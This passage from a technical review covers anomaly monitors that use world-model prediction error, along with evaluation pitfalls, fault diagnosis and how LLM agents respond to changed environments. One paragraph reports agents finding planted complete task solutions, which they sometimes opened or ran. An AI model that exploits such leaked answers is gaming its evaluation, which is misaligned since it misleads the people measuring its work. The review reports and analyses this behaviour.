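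CUSUM suffers more from the same weakness because it adds up the errors from the difficult part of the task, so a long grip with large but normal errors could take the total past h. The designer has to standardise the errors for each part of the task before adding them up. A surprise score already includes this step if the world model predicts its own uncertainty correctly.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a baseline that moves with time to monitor task progress rather than predict outcomes. They train a linear function to estimate from a robot policy's internal activity how much of the task remains, on a scale from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The score is this estimate minus the fraction that would remain at that step in a successful episode of average length. If the average is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100, so an estimate of 0.7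 gives a score of 0.2. The same estimate would be normal at step 60.

Both this method and CheckVLA's set the baseline by time step, so a robot that is merely slow can look abnormal. If a successful episode takes 250 steps instead of 200, a fifth of the task remains at step 200 when none should, so the score is 0.2, the same as for the robot that was behind at step 100. With CheckVLA, a robot that reaches for a cup 20 steps late may still be gripping it when the threshold has already dropped to the level for driving. A baseline for each stage of the task would avoid this, but the monitor would then have to recognise the stage correctly, even in episodes where something has gone wrong.

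## Testing whether the monitor detects real changes

To test a monitor, researchers usually introduce a change at a known step of a simulated episode and check whether the monitor's scores rise. Comparing the scores after the change with those before it in the same episode can produce a high AUROC even if the monitor hasn't detected the change.

Prediction errors drift during an episode even when the world stays the same. Suppose the cart is easier to predict on the open floor where a delivery starts than among the shelves where it ends. Its surprise score averages 1.0 in the first half and 1.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. A random late score then exceeds a random early one about 76% of the time. If a researcher introduces a change with no effect halfway through, the detector still gets an AUROC of 0.76, and a detector that only counts steps gets 1.

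### An unchanged twin for every changed episode

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, remove this drift with a "matched-time" comparison:

1. Fit each detector on clean episodes from a trained agent that no longer learns.
2. Run two more episodes with the same random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in the simulation.
3. Introduce a change into one of them at a fixed step.
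4. Compare the scores after that step with the twin's scores at the same steps, and calculate the AUROC from these two sets.

A clock now gets exactly 0.5, because it gives both twins the same score at every step.

The researchers tested eight detectors on nine kinds of change in LunarLander, with 20 changed episodes of each kind. Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.90 in the before-and-after comparison and 0.54 against the twins. The researchers also ran the before-and-after comparison on clean episodes, pretending that a change had happened a third of the way through. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.81, and five other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68, including PEDM, the ensemble method that scores an outcome by its nearest guess. PEDM's average AUROC on the changed episodes fell from 0.935 in the before-and-after comparison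 to 0.874 against the twins, which was still the highest of the eight.

The twins are better controls for sensor faults than for changes in what actions do. The researchers created sensor faults by altering the recording of a finished episode, so the two versions differ only in the fault. For changes in what actions do, they had to run the changed episode live. The twins then drift apart as the agent reacts, so the comparison includes the later consequences of the change as well as the change itself. This affects how to interpret the result for the "stuck actuator", a fault in which the lander keeps repeating an old engine command. The input detector based on the density of the training data detected this fault best, with an AUROC of 0.919. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault soon pushes the lander into unusual positions, and warn against concluding that the detector identifies actuator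 faults as such.

AUROC also doesn't measure how long a monitor takes to raise an alarm. PEDM took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps, because its threshold was the largest error in the clean validation data. Its scores were usually higher than the twin's but stayed below that threshold until late in the episode.

Detection also depends heavily on the size of the change. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement of the lander was 15% larger than it should have been, and 0.927 when movements were 120% larger. These figures are for single steps, so combining scores over many steps could still detect the smaller change. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.608 would correspond to a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM on independent scores would detect that shift in about 75 steps, with one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

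### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The same three researchers ran a much larger test in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026. The test covered LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies in each environment and refitted the detectors for each policy, which makes the results less likely to depend on the quirks of one agent.

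They also fixed the strength of each change before running any detector on it, by measuring how much the change altered the episodes. Otherwise a researcher can, even unintentionally, choose strengths that suit a favourite method. Of 54 combinations of environment and change, 39 gave five usable levels of strength. The main comparison uses the four changes that did so in all six environments.

The study's own detector, ACTI, starts from the fact that a large prediction error is ambiguous. The transition may be abnormal, or it may simply be hard to predict. ACTI therefore uses a second model that runs backwards, estimating the previous observation from the next one and the action. Its basic quantity is

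log p(o'|o,a) − log q(o|o',a)

where p is the forward model and q the backward one. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should roughly cancel. ACTI then subtracts the average of this quantity at the same step of clean episodes, divides by its standard deviation there, and ignores the sign. The final score is the average over the last 20 steps.

The table gives averages over the four changes, five strengths and six environments. The delay is the number of steps from the change to the first alarm.

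| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Outcome, given observation and action | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | Outcome, given observation only | 0.949 | 17.5 |
| PEDM | Outcome, given observation and action | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| Single forward model | Outcome, given observation and action | 0.911 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | Recent series of observations | 0.905 | 46.4 |
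| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predictions | 0.864 | 27.1 |
| Distance from training average | Present observation | 0.827 | 53.1 |
| Density of training data | Present observation | 0.715 | 47.2 |

The detectors that compare a prediction with an outcome did better than those that look only at the present observation, and they flagged changes much sooner. ACTI's advantage over PEDM was largest for weak changes. At the lowest strength, ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827, while at the highest strengths the gap was 0.01 to 0.02. ACTI was also about 127 times faster to compute.

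A CUSUM ranked near the bottom, with an AUROC of 0.740 and a delay of 182.5 steps. But this version added up deviations in the observations, so we can't infer from its result how well a CUSUM would work on prediction errors.

The researchers set each threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so nearly every detector also gave an alarm on about 5% of clean steps. A detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would raise its first alarm after 20 steps on average. ACTI's delay of 11.1 steps was shorter, but not by a wide margin. The slower detectors took longer than random firing would, probably because their scores change slowly and a low score tends to stay low. The delays are useful for comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate, but they don't predict how long a usable monitor would take, because no operator would accept so many false alarms.

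### The backward model turned out to be unnecessary

The researchers also tested a version of ACTI with only the forward model, keeping the same network size, per-step calibration and smoothing. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than full ACTI's, which is within the uncertainty. It raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner, and its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly but significantly higher. The researchers therefore recommend the forward-only version over full ACTI.

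Adding a backward model may have helped little for two reasons. Subtracting the clean average at each step may already remove the difficulty that the backward model was supposed to cancel. The forward and backward models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the comparison to add much. Ordinary outcome prediction error is therefore enough for a monitor if the designer scores it well.

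At the middle strength, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The 0.040 gain is about the size of ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores each transition by itself, so PEDM might well match ACTI's performance if its scores were smoothed.

Calibrating each step separately, instead of using one average for the whole episode, raised AUROC by 0.009 and cut the delay by about 16 steps. This method involves no such trade-off, at least when episodes follow a regular course.

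### Changed dynamics on familiar observations

Three of the four changes in the main comparison are faults in the observations. The researchers added random noise, set readings to zero at random, or shifted all the readings and made them more variable. They applied these faults to finished recordings, so the agent never acted on a faulty reading. The fourth change, a stuck actuator, is the only one that alters what actions do. The average of 0.958 is therefore mostly a result about sensor faults, which an input detector also has a fair chance of finding.

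Some of the changes that qualified in only one or a few environments are more like a polished floor. In the "scaled" case, every movement is up to 150% larger than it should be. In the "gradual" case, the scaling builds up over a few hundred steps. In the "one action" case, movements are up to 80% smaller, but only when the agent chooses one particular action. In the "delayed" case, the detector receives observations that are up to ten steps old. The table gives AUROC.

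| Environment and change | Distance from training average | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, scaled | 0.537 | 0.948 | 0.96 |
| LunarLander, scaled | 0.545 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| LunarLander, gradual | 0.533 | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| Breakout, gradual | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.808 |
| Acrobot, one action | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.630 |
| Breakout, one action | 0.419 | 0.600 | 0.894 |
| LunarLander, delayed | 0.504 | 0.733 | 0.68 |
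| Breakout, delayed | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.680 |

In Acrobot and LunarLander, the input detector stays close to 0.5, as expected when inputs are unchanged, and the outcome detectors do better every time. The Acrobot test with scaled movements provides the best evidence in the study that prediction error can reveal changed dynamics while observations still look familiar.

The results for Breakout are less clear, and the input detector beat PEDM on the gradual change. The researchers could not alter the game's physics as directly as in the other simulations, so they applied the change to what the agent observed. The observations themselves may have looked wrong as a result.

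None of the fifteen detectors scored above 0.65 on Acrobot's one-action change. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The change affects only the steps on which the agent takes that action, which had to be between 20% and 80% of clean steps for the case to qualify. Suppose the figure is 20%. A detector that recognised every affected step perfectly and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

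Smoothing can raise this by carrying evidence over to neighbouring steps. A monitor that kept a separate record for each action might raise it further, since it would not mix the affected steps with normal ones.

These harder cases also come from few environments. Scaled and gradual changes did not qualify in HalfCheetah, Ant or Humanoid, because strong versions made the simulation unstable. The one-action and delayed cases each failed to qualify in four of the six environments. The stuck actuator is therefore the study's only test of changed dynamics on a walking or running body.

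### Why the action mattered so little

Giving ACTI the agent's action raised its AUROC by only 0.010 on average. Liu and colleagues found that the action input raised CheckVLA's timely recall from 48.6% to 77.9%. AUROC and timely recall are not directly comparable, but the contrast is too large for that alone to explain.

The likely reason is that the observation implied nearly every action. In Acrobot, LunarLander and Breakout, the policies took a random action only 5% of the time. A model without the action input can then detect even a stuck actuator. If a cart always brakes at a certain spot and one day does not slow down there, a model that has learned only how the cart usually moves will also have a large prediction error.

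CheckVLA's robot, by contrast, commits to 50 actions at a time. After a cup slips from its grip, the robot's current action can no longer be inferred from the latest image, so the monitor needs the actual actions as input.

The action made a much larger difference than the average of 0.010 when LunarLander's observations were delayed. ACTI scored 0.517 without the action and about 0.68 with it. Two consecutive delayed observations are consistent with each other, so the only mismatch is with the recorded action.

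The measured benefit also depended on the testing method. In an early trial with a single policy and the before-and-after comparison, the action input seemed to add 0.09, nine times what it added in the full test.

### Could simple statistics do the same job?

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, argue that a detector needs neither a world model nor the agent's actions. For each sensor reading, DEEDEE calculates two numbers over the last ten steps. One is the average. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

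s × exp(−Σ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)² / σ²)

where x₁₀ is the latest value, the sum runs over the other nine, and s and σ are settings. An isolation forest, a standard method that scores how easily random splits separate a point from the rest of the data, then rates how unusual the pair of numbers is. The idea is that most changes shift either the general level of a signal or its short-term shape. Fitting the detector takes about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM.

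The strongest results involve noise that is correlated from one step to the next. When the researchers applied such noise to the state itself, so that it altered what happened next, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in all 12 tests. With medium noise in Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, DEEDEE scored 0.87 and PEDM scored 0.55.

The results for other changes in dynamics are mixed. In Pusher, where an arm pushes an object, DEEDEE beat PEDM in nine of ten tests. In Reacher, PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 on four of the five severe changes, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72.

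Aljaafari and colleagues labelled the steps before a change as normal and the steps after it as changed, within the same episode, rather than using unchanged twins. A ten-step average of an arm's position naturally changes as the arm approaches its target, so this drift could account for part of DEEDEE's score. OOD-RL-Bench appeared nine months later, and its study of fifteen detectors does not include DEEDEE, so the two lines of work have not been compared directly.

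That study tested similar methods, and they did fairly well overall. DEXTER, which extracts hundreds of features instead of two, scored 0.905, and a simpler set of time-series features scored 0.898. But on Acrobot's scaled movements they scored 0.766 and 0.621, compared with 0.948 for PEDM. The evidence so far suggests that simple statistics are a strong baseline and take little compute. They seem good at detecting changes in the general pattern of movement, but unreliable when only the link between an action and its outcome has changed.

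### Monitors that get credit for waiting

Researchers often test monitors on robots by checking whether they can predict which episodes will fail. Most of these tests end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but let failures run until a time limit. Failed episodes are therefore longer, which gives a monitor that can raise an alarm at any step more chances to do so. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this extra time by applying the same calibration and alarm rules to a clock as to published monitors.

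On the simulated task PushT, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 71.2% for FIPER, a monitor that combines the novelty of camera images with the variability of the policy's planned actions. Every failure in the test ran to the 38-step limit, so the clock caught all of them from elapsed time alone, and it wrongly flagged only about 6% of the successes. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks.

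The best balanced accuracy that any clock can reach follows from the lengths of the episodes alone:

(1 + D) / 2

Here D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have ended. If successes and failures have the same distribution of lengths, D is zero and the clock does no better than chance. In 21 of 25 published sets of robot episodes, the ceiling was at least 76%. A test on 816 new episodes from one fixed policy confirmed the cause. The clock scored 50% when episode length was fixed and 96.5% when episodes stopped at success.

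Episode length has confounded other evaluations too. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that successful episodes on one benchmark took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and that the number of steps alone separated them perfectly. When only the first five planning steps of every episode were compared, the paper's four detectors had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.63. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a similar restriction reduced one monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

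A matched-time comparison avoids the problem, but it needs a simulator that can replay an episode. For recordings of real robots, Li and colleagues compare only episodes that are still running at a chosen step, so the clock again does no better than chance. A quarter of the way through PushT, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53.3%. The drawback is that at later steps, a larger share of the remaining successes are unusually slow. Giving less credit for late alarms also helps, and under such a scoring rule the clock never did significantly better than FIPER.

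Li and colleagues also built a monitor of outcome prediction error. Five networks predict the robot's next movement from its present state and action, and the score is the squared error divided by the predicted variance. Adding the score to a failure predictor that used the task, the elapsed time and basic motion data raised its AUROC by only 0.0099, half the gain the researchers had decided in advance would be useful. Nobody had changed the environment in these episodes, and a robot can fail through clumsiness while everything responds as expected, so the result is weak evidence about whether the score detects changes. But it counts against using the score as a general warning of failure.

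Even a fair accuracy score doesn't show whether an alarm is worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored simulated robots to saved points in an episode and compared what happened with and without an intervention. If the only response is to stop and start again, even an ideal detector could have a false-alarm rate of at most 2.0% to 3.3% before the unnecessary restarts outweighed the benefit of stopping early.

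### A checklist for judging a detector

- Look for a clean comparison at the same time step, either an unchanged twin or other episodes still running at that point.
- See how a clock does under the same rules. If it scores nearly as well, the detector may only be measuring time.
- Read the results for each change separately. Noise on a sensor and a weaker motor are different problems, and an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.
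- Compare the detector with an input-novelty detector on changes that leave the observations looking normal.
- Check that the rival methods had the same smoothing and calibration, and that someone tested the detector without its supposedly essential part.
- Find out whether the researchers fixed the strength of the changes and the alarm threshold before seeing the results, and how many separately trained agents they used.
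- Ask for the detection delay and the number of false alarms per episode at the same threshold.

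## Working out what has changed after an alarm

An alarm shows that predictions have started to fail, but not why. A worn brake, a faulty distance sensor and a polished floor can all make the cart's stopping distance look 20 cm too long, and each needs a different repair.

The log may also be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, points out that a gap between prediction and observation may come from an out-of-date observation, or from an action that the agent proposed but never carried out. For example, a safety system may have replaced the cart's brake command with a gentler one. If the world model then learns from the proposed command and the actual result, it learns to predict that result from an action the cart never took. The operators should therefore first check that the cart carried out the agent's command.

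### A procedure for the cart

Several of the following steps use probes, which are low-effort actions that an agent takes mainly to test whether its predictions still hold. A later section covers the risks of probing, so we assume here that the cart has an empty aisle to itself.

1. **Repeat the observation.** Park the cart and measure the distance to the same wall ten times. If the readings jump about, the sensor has a loose connection or something similar. If they agree, the sensor could still be wrong, because one that always reads 10% long gives the same wrong answer ten times.
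2. **Compare independent sensors.** The cart can also measure distance by counting the turns of its wheels. If the distance sensor records a 2.2 m stop and the wheel counter records 2.0 m, the distance sensor looks guilty. But wheels that lock and slide on a polished floor would produce the same disagreement. It is better to compare the two while the cart rolls slowly, without braking, between posts a known distance apart.
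3. **Repeat a harmless action.** Make the same hard stop several more times. If the stops return to normal, the cause was probably noise or a puddle.
4. **See which actions and outcomes are affected.** Brake gently instead of hard, and brake in an aisle that the contractor did not polish.
5. **Compare the explanations.** Work out what each one predicts for every test, and see which comes closest to the results.

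The table gives the average reading that each explanation predicts, assuming that a worn brake weakens every stop by the same proportion and that polish matters only when the cart brakes hard enough to slide.

| Test | Nothing wrong | Worn brake | Sensor reads 10% long | Polished floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop, usual aisle | 2.0 m | 2.2 m | 2.2 m | 2.2 m |
| Slow roll between posts 10 m apart | 10.0 m | 10.0 m | 11.0 m | 10.0 m |
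| Gentle stop, usual aisle | 4.0 m | 4.4 m | 4.4 m | 4.0 m |
| Hard stop, unpolished aisle | 2.0 m | 2.2 m | 2.2 m | 2.0 m |

All three faults predict the same hard stop in the usual aisle. Another hundred of those stops would make it very clear that something had changed and would give no clue what it was. The other tests are much more useful. If the slow roll reads 10.05 m, the distance sensor is fine. If four gentle stops then average 4.05 m, and gentle stops vary by the usual 0.2 m, the log-likelihood ratio between the polished floor and the worn brake is

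4 × [(4.05 − 4.4)² − (4.05 − 4.0)²] / (2 × 0.2²) = 6

so the results are about 400 times as likely if the floor is to blame.

This comparison only ranks the explanations on the list. The highest-ranked one might still be wrong, so the operators should also check that its prediction errors look like ordinary noise. If its predictions keep missing in the same direction, the real cause is probably not on the list.

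Repeating an action is the main way to tell noise from a lasting change. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses text puzzles in which a key may fail to open a chest because it jammed or because the lock has changed. The agent observes "nothing" in both cases. With each failure, an ideal agent suspects more strongly that the lock has changed. Suppose keys jam at random 10% of the time and 1% of locks have changed. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the lock has changed is 9% after one failure, 50% after two and 91% after three.

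### Letting a world model compare the explanations

The table for a cart is easy to fill in by hand. For a robot arm with a camera, a world model that takes actions as input can fill it in. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called ACTUS. It keeps the world model fixed and considers several ways a robot might distort its commands, such as rotating or weakening every movement. For each kind and size of distortion, the model predicts what the robot would have observed. ACTUS then picks the distortion whose predictions best match what the robot did observe, and corrects later commands to cancel it.

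To detect a distortion in the first place, ACTUS uses the score

s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r is the prediction error, Σ is the covariance of normal errors, and each column of J is the direction in which one kind of distortion would push the prediction. The score therefore keeps only the part of the error that a distorted command could have caused. This matters because total prediction error can even fall when a motor weakens. A weaker motor moves the robot less, and small movements are easier to predict.

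ACTUS correctly identified the main distortion in 59 of 64 simulated tests. In PushT, the block-pushing task, a robot that ignored the distortion in its commands succeeded 65.0% of the time. The success rate rose to 86.2% with ACTUS, compared with 86.4% for a robot given the true distortion at the same moment. On a harder task with a cube, the corresponding rates were 37.8% for the robot that ignored the distortion, 43.2% with ACTUS and 44.0% for the robot given the true distortion.

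The researchers also tested a real robot arm, offsetting its base joint by 10° in a way that the joint's own sensor didn't register. Using the wrist camera, ACTUS estimated the offset at 10.1°. Correcting for it cut the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the arm's normal variation. An independent sensor can therefore reveal a fault that the obvious sensor misses.

In most of the simulations, ACTUS pooled evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault. A robot working alone on the cube task needed 16 episodes to get 86% of the benefit of knowing the true distortion. The method also covers only distorted commands, so it could identify the cart's worn brake but not a faulty distance sensor. It does check for errors that no distortion on its list can explain, and these at least show that something else is wrong. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026)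 similarly separates changes in properties that its model represents, such as those of the motors, from disturbances that it does not, such as an unexpected contact.

A robot can also use rival models to choose its next test. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes an earlier robot, by Bongard and colleagues, that tried to work out the shape of its body after damage. It kept 16 candidate models, simulated 36 possible actions in each, and carried out the action on which the models disagreed most. It repeated this until it had performed 15 actions, but only half of the runs led to a correct model.

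### Why language models struggle to diagnose a robot

In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose faults in a simulated robot. Dan put one or two faults into the robot's navigation software, hid the code, and asked the models to pick the cause from a list. The models could run tests within a limited budget. In one case, the robot steered too weakly and also lacked a cap that should have slowed it down in turns. Claude Opus 5.5 ruled out the missing cap because the robot kept to its rated speed of 0.6 m/s on a long straight. But another line of code enforced that limit, so the result would have been the same with or without the cap.

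Opus 5.5 named the full cause in 42 of 94 tasks. In 46 of its 52 failures, it already had enough results to identify the cause, so badly chosen tests were only a small part of the problem. Dan then gave four models the same measurements, chosen to point to the right answer.

| What the models received | Correct diagnoses out of 94 |
|---|---|
| Measurements only | 27 to 38 |
| Measurements and the simulator's prediction for each possible cause | 89 to 94 |

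The models in this comparison were Opus 5.5, GPT 6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When they wrote their own predictions for each cause instead, their scores did not detectably improve. The simulator's predictions reduce the task to looking up a match, so the high scores in the second row are unsurprising. The low scores in the first row suggest that the models could not work out what each explanation implied, which a good world model could tell them. The prompt did not mention that there might be two faults, which may have lowered the scores on the 50 tasks that had two.

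When Dan let Opus 5.5 see and repair the code, 49 of its 50 repairs on the two-fault tasks passed all the hidden checks, most of which were simulated drives, but only 17 of those 49 removed both faults. A repair to the cart could also leave a second fault in place. If the cart has a worn brake and a polished floor, whichever allows less braking force limits every hard stop, and the readings match the worn-brake column in all four tests. The floor can be identified as a cause only after a mechanic replaces the brake and the stops are still long.

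### Blaming the sensor

Some systems skip the diagnosis and always blame the same thing. The sensor filter by Zollicoffer and colleagues, which an earlier section introduced briefly, always blames the observation. For an agent with several sensors, it works as follows:

1. During training, hide sensors at random, so that the world model learns to cope without some of them.
2. At each step in use, compute the Bayesian surprise, or how much the readings change the model's estimate of the situation.
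3. If the surprise is abnormally high, try smaller sets of sensors and find one that produces little surprise.
4. Choose the next action using only those sensors.

In the single-camera version, the agent has no other sensor to switch to. The world model tries to reconstruct each image without using any history. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the system cleans up the image and tries again. If that fails too, it ignores the image and acts on the model's own predictions until an acceptable image arrives. This could give a car time to pull over during a short camera failure.

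The filter was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots try to reach goals without hitting hazards. The sensors were corrupted with glare, random noise, blocked views and other faults. The filter generally kept the agent's score higher than the alternatives did, including when five of the car's sensors failed at once. On Cosmos, a model that generates video, the single-camera version raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 when most of the input was corrupted.

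All of these experiments corrupted the observations without changing the world, and in the multi-sensor tests at least one sensor always stayed clean. Attributing the errors to a sensor was therefore always correct. The results are good evidence that the filter helps with bad sensors, but none of the experiments tested what it does when the world has changed.

Suppose the cart uses this filter on the polished floor, and its wheels lock and slide for the last 20 cm. The distance sensor and the camera both show a stop of 2.2 m, but the wheel counter shows 2.0 m, as the world model predicted. The filter keeps the wheel counter's reading and discards the two correct ones. Surprise then drops, so the alarm stops, and the cart's estimate of its position is off by 20 cm. The same thing happens at the next stop. A CUSUM that runs on the filtered readings will never detect the change of floor, because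 the filter has already removed the evidence for it.

The single-camera version is probably less exposed to this. It checks only whether the model can reconstruct an image, so it should accept a clear picture of the cart in the wrong place, which makes it closer to an input-novelty detector. But if glare makes it reject the camera for a while, the cart will steer by predictions that assume the old floor.

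A designer who wants such a filter can limit the danger by running the alarm on the unfiltered readings. It would also help if the filter kept readings from independent sensors that agree with one another, even when they all disagree with the model.

### Blaming the model

The opposite policy is to trust the observation and change the model. In da Silva and colleagues' method, the agent keeps several partial models of its environment and uses whichever best predicts its recent observations. If none predicts well enough, it starts a new one. In the researchers' tests, which included a simple changing environment and a noisy one, the method did better than two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

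Suppose the cart has its usual model for dry floors and another for wet floors, which predicts stops of 2.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. On the polished floor, the dry model is wrong but fits better on average than the wet one, so an agent that can only switch between existing models would stay with it. A new model that predicts 2.2 m fits slightly better with each stop, so an agent that can create models will eventually add it. If the agent also keeps its old models, the cart can return to the dry-floor model if the polish wears off, without learning it again.

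This policy fails if the distance sensor is at fault. The cart learns a new model in which hard stops take 2.2 m. That model predicts the faulty readings very well, so the surprise goes away, much as it does when a single model keeps learning (see the next section). The cart now brakes too early and stops short of every loading bay. When a technician replaces the sensor, the correct readings will set off the alarm.

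The ACTUS experiments include some evidence that changing the wrong part wastes effort. Li and colleagues compared ACTUS with five methods that respond to prediction errors by adjusting the world model or adding to it. On PushT, ACTUS gained 21.2 percentage points over doing nothing. The best of the other methods gained 2.3, and the remaining four did worse than doing nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that the adjusted models may have absorbed the robot's fault. However, two of the methods added about 1.5 points on PushT when they ran together with ACTUS.

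Both policies can do harm, but wrongly rejecting the observation is usually harder to recover from. If the cart learns a bad model, it still uses the readings, and somebody can compare them with another sensor. If it rejects good readings, it loses the information that would have exposed the mistake. It is safer to treat "the sensor is wrong" and "the world has changed" as competing explanations, and to run a test that can distinguish them before acting on either. The cart can do this with one slow roll between two posts.

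### What language-model agents do with a surprise

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Their system, AGNI, starts from a task an agent has already solved and looks for an assumption the solution relied on, such as permission to write files in a certain folder. It then breaks that assumption without telling the agent. AGNI keeps the new task only if the old solution fails and a different one works.

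Seven models attempted the original and changed versions of three sets of tasks. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the changed ones. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (94.5% against 89.4%) but fewer of the changed versions (61.9% against 74.2%).

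The most useful result for diagnosis comes from following each run on the first set through several stages:

| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed what it was | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed the change about equally often. After noticing it, GPT-5.5 nearly always diagnosed it and changed its approach, whereas Grok-4.20 often did not. Weaker models were generally more likely to retry what had just failed. A better alarm would have helped Grok-4.20 little in the many runs where it had already noticed the problem. GPT-5.5 may have had some advantage because Singh and colleagues used it both to build the tasks and to judge the stages.

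Telling the agents exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. So most of the loss came from having to discover and diagnose the change during the task, and the rest from not finding a way around it. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.5% on changed tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

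Singh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows its success on tasks it had not seen in training.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half as many ordinary tasks, plus a changed version of each | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

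Ordinary training mostly taught the model to solve ordinary tasks, so the gap between the two columns grew. Including changed tasks in training helped far more. In the last row, the model labelled each action "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" or "verify", which seems to have encouraged it to stop and investigate. Rewarding particular labels added less than one percentage point at best, and one such scheme cut success on changed tasks to 25.1%. AGNI produced both the training and the test changes, so the improvement may not extend to very different changes. On a harder set of tasks, training on changed versions raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

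*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing something and using it. The researchers put complete task solutions where agents were likely to come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which covers everyday jobs like managing email, in 97.5% of runs one model read that a command would return the full solution, but it tried the command in only 0.5%.

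More reasoning made agents more likely to use what they found, while a dedicated file-editing tool made them less likely to. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the editor go straight to familiar routines instead of examining their surroundings. An agent may also have had a decent reason to leave the file alone, since copying a planted answer looks a lot like cheating.

This experiment measures whether agents use unexpected information. The agents never stated what they expected to find, so it does not measure outcome prediction error. The agent in *EvoBelief* (2026) comes closer because it writes down its expectations before acting and checks them afterwards, much like the EOCV agent described earlier.

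### Results on newer models

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested several models newer than those in these two studies, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each episode, the agent sees a series of cases, such as loan or hospital decisions, and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can learn the rule by running unlimited probes on cases it makes up. Partway through, without announcement, the rule starts to use a different factor and reverses the effect of another.

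Six of the eight models had learned enough of the rule that changing it lowered their accuracy, by an average of 26.9 points immediately afterwards. By the end of the episode, their accuracy was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level. When asked to describe the rule before and after the change, the agents gave identical descriptions in 36.3% of eligible episodes. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.7% for identifying what had changed, GPT-6 Sol 47.6% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 10.0%.

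The reversed factor was harder to spot than the replaced one. In 17.7% of episodes, agents identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while in 4.1% they identified the reversal but missed the replacement. A reversal is like a change in meaning, because the same number on the same form now requires the opposite response.

Agents that repeated their earlier probes after the change were more likely to identify it, which fits the cart procedure. A repeated probe gives a direct before-and-after comparison. But when the researchers forced agents to run more probes, the average number of different probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8 and accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The researchers suspect the agents chose uninformative probes, but they did not measure probe quality directly.

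In practice, an agent may also face noise and several changes together. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a small grid game where the agent sometimes misreads squares, hazards spread, and moves become less reliable partway through. No model won more than half of its games at any grid size. The agents received a log of failed moves and of some changes in the environment, so they often had evidence that something had gone wrong. They still had to decide whether a failed move was bad luck or a sign that moves had become less reliable.

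## Changes that leave every prediction correct

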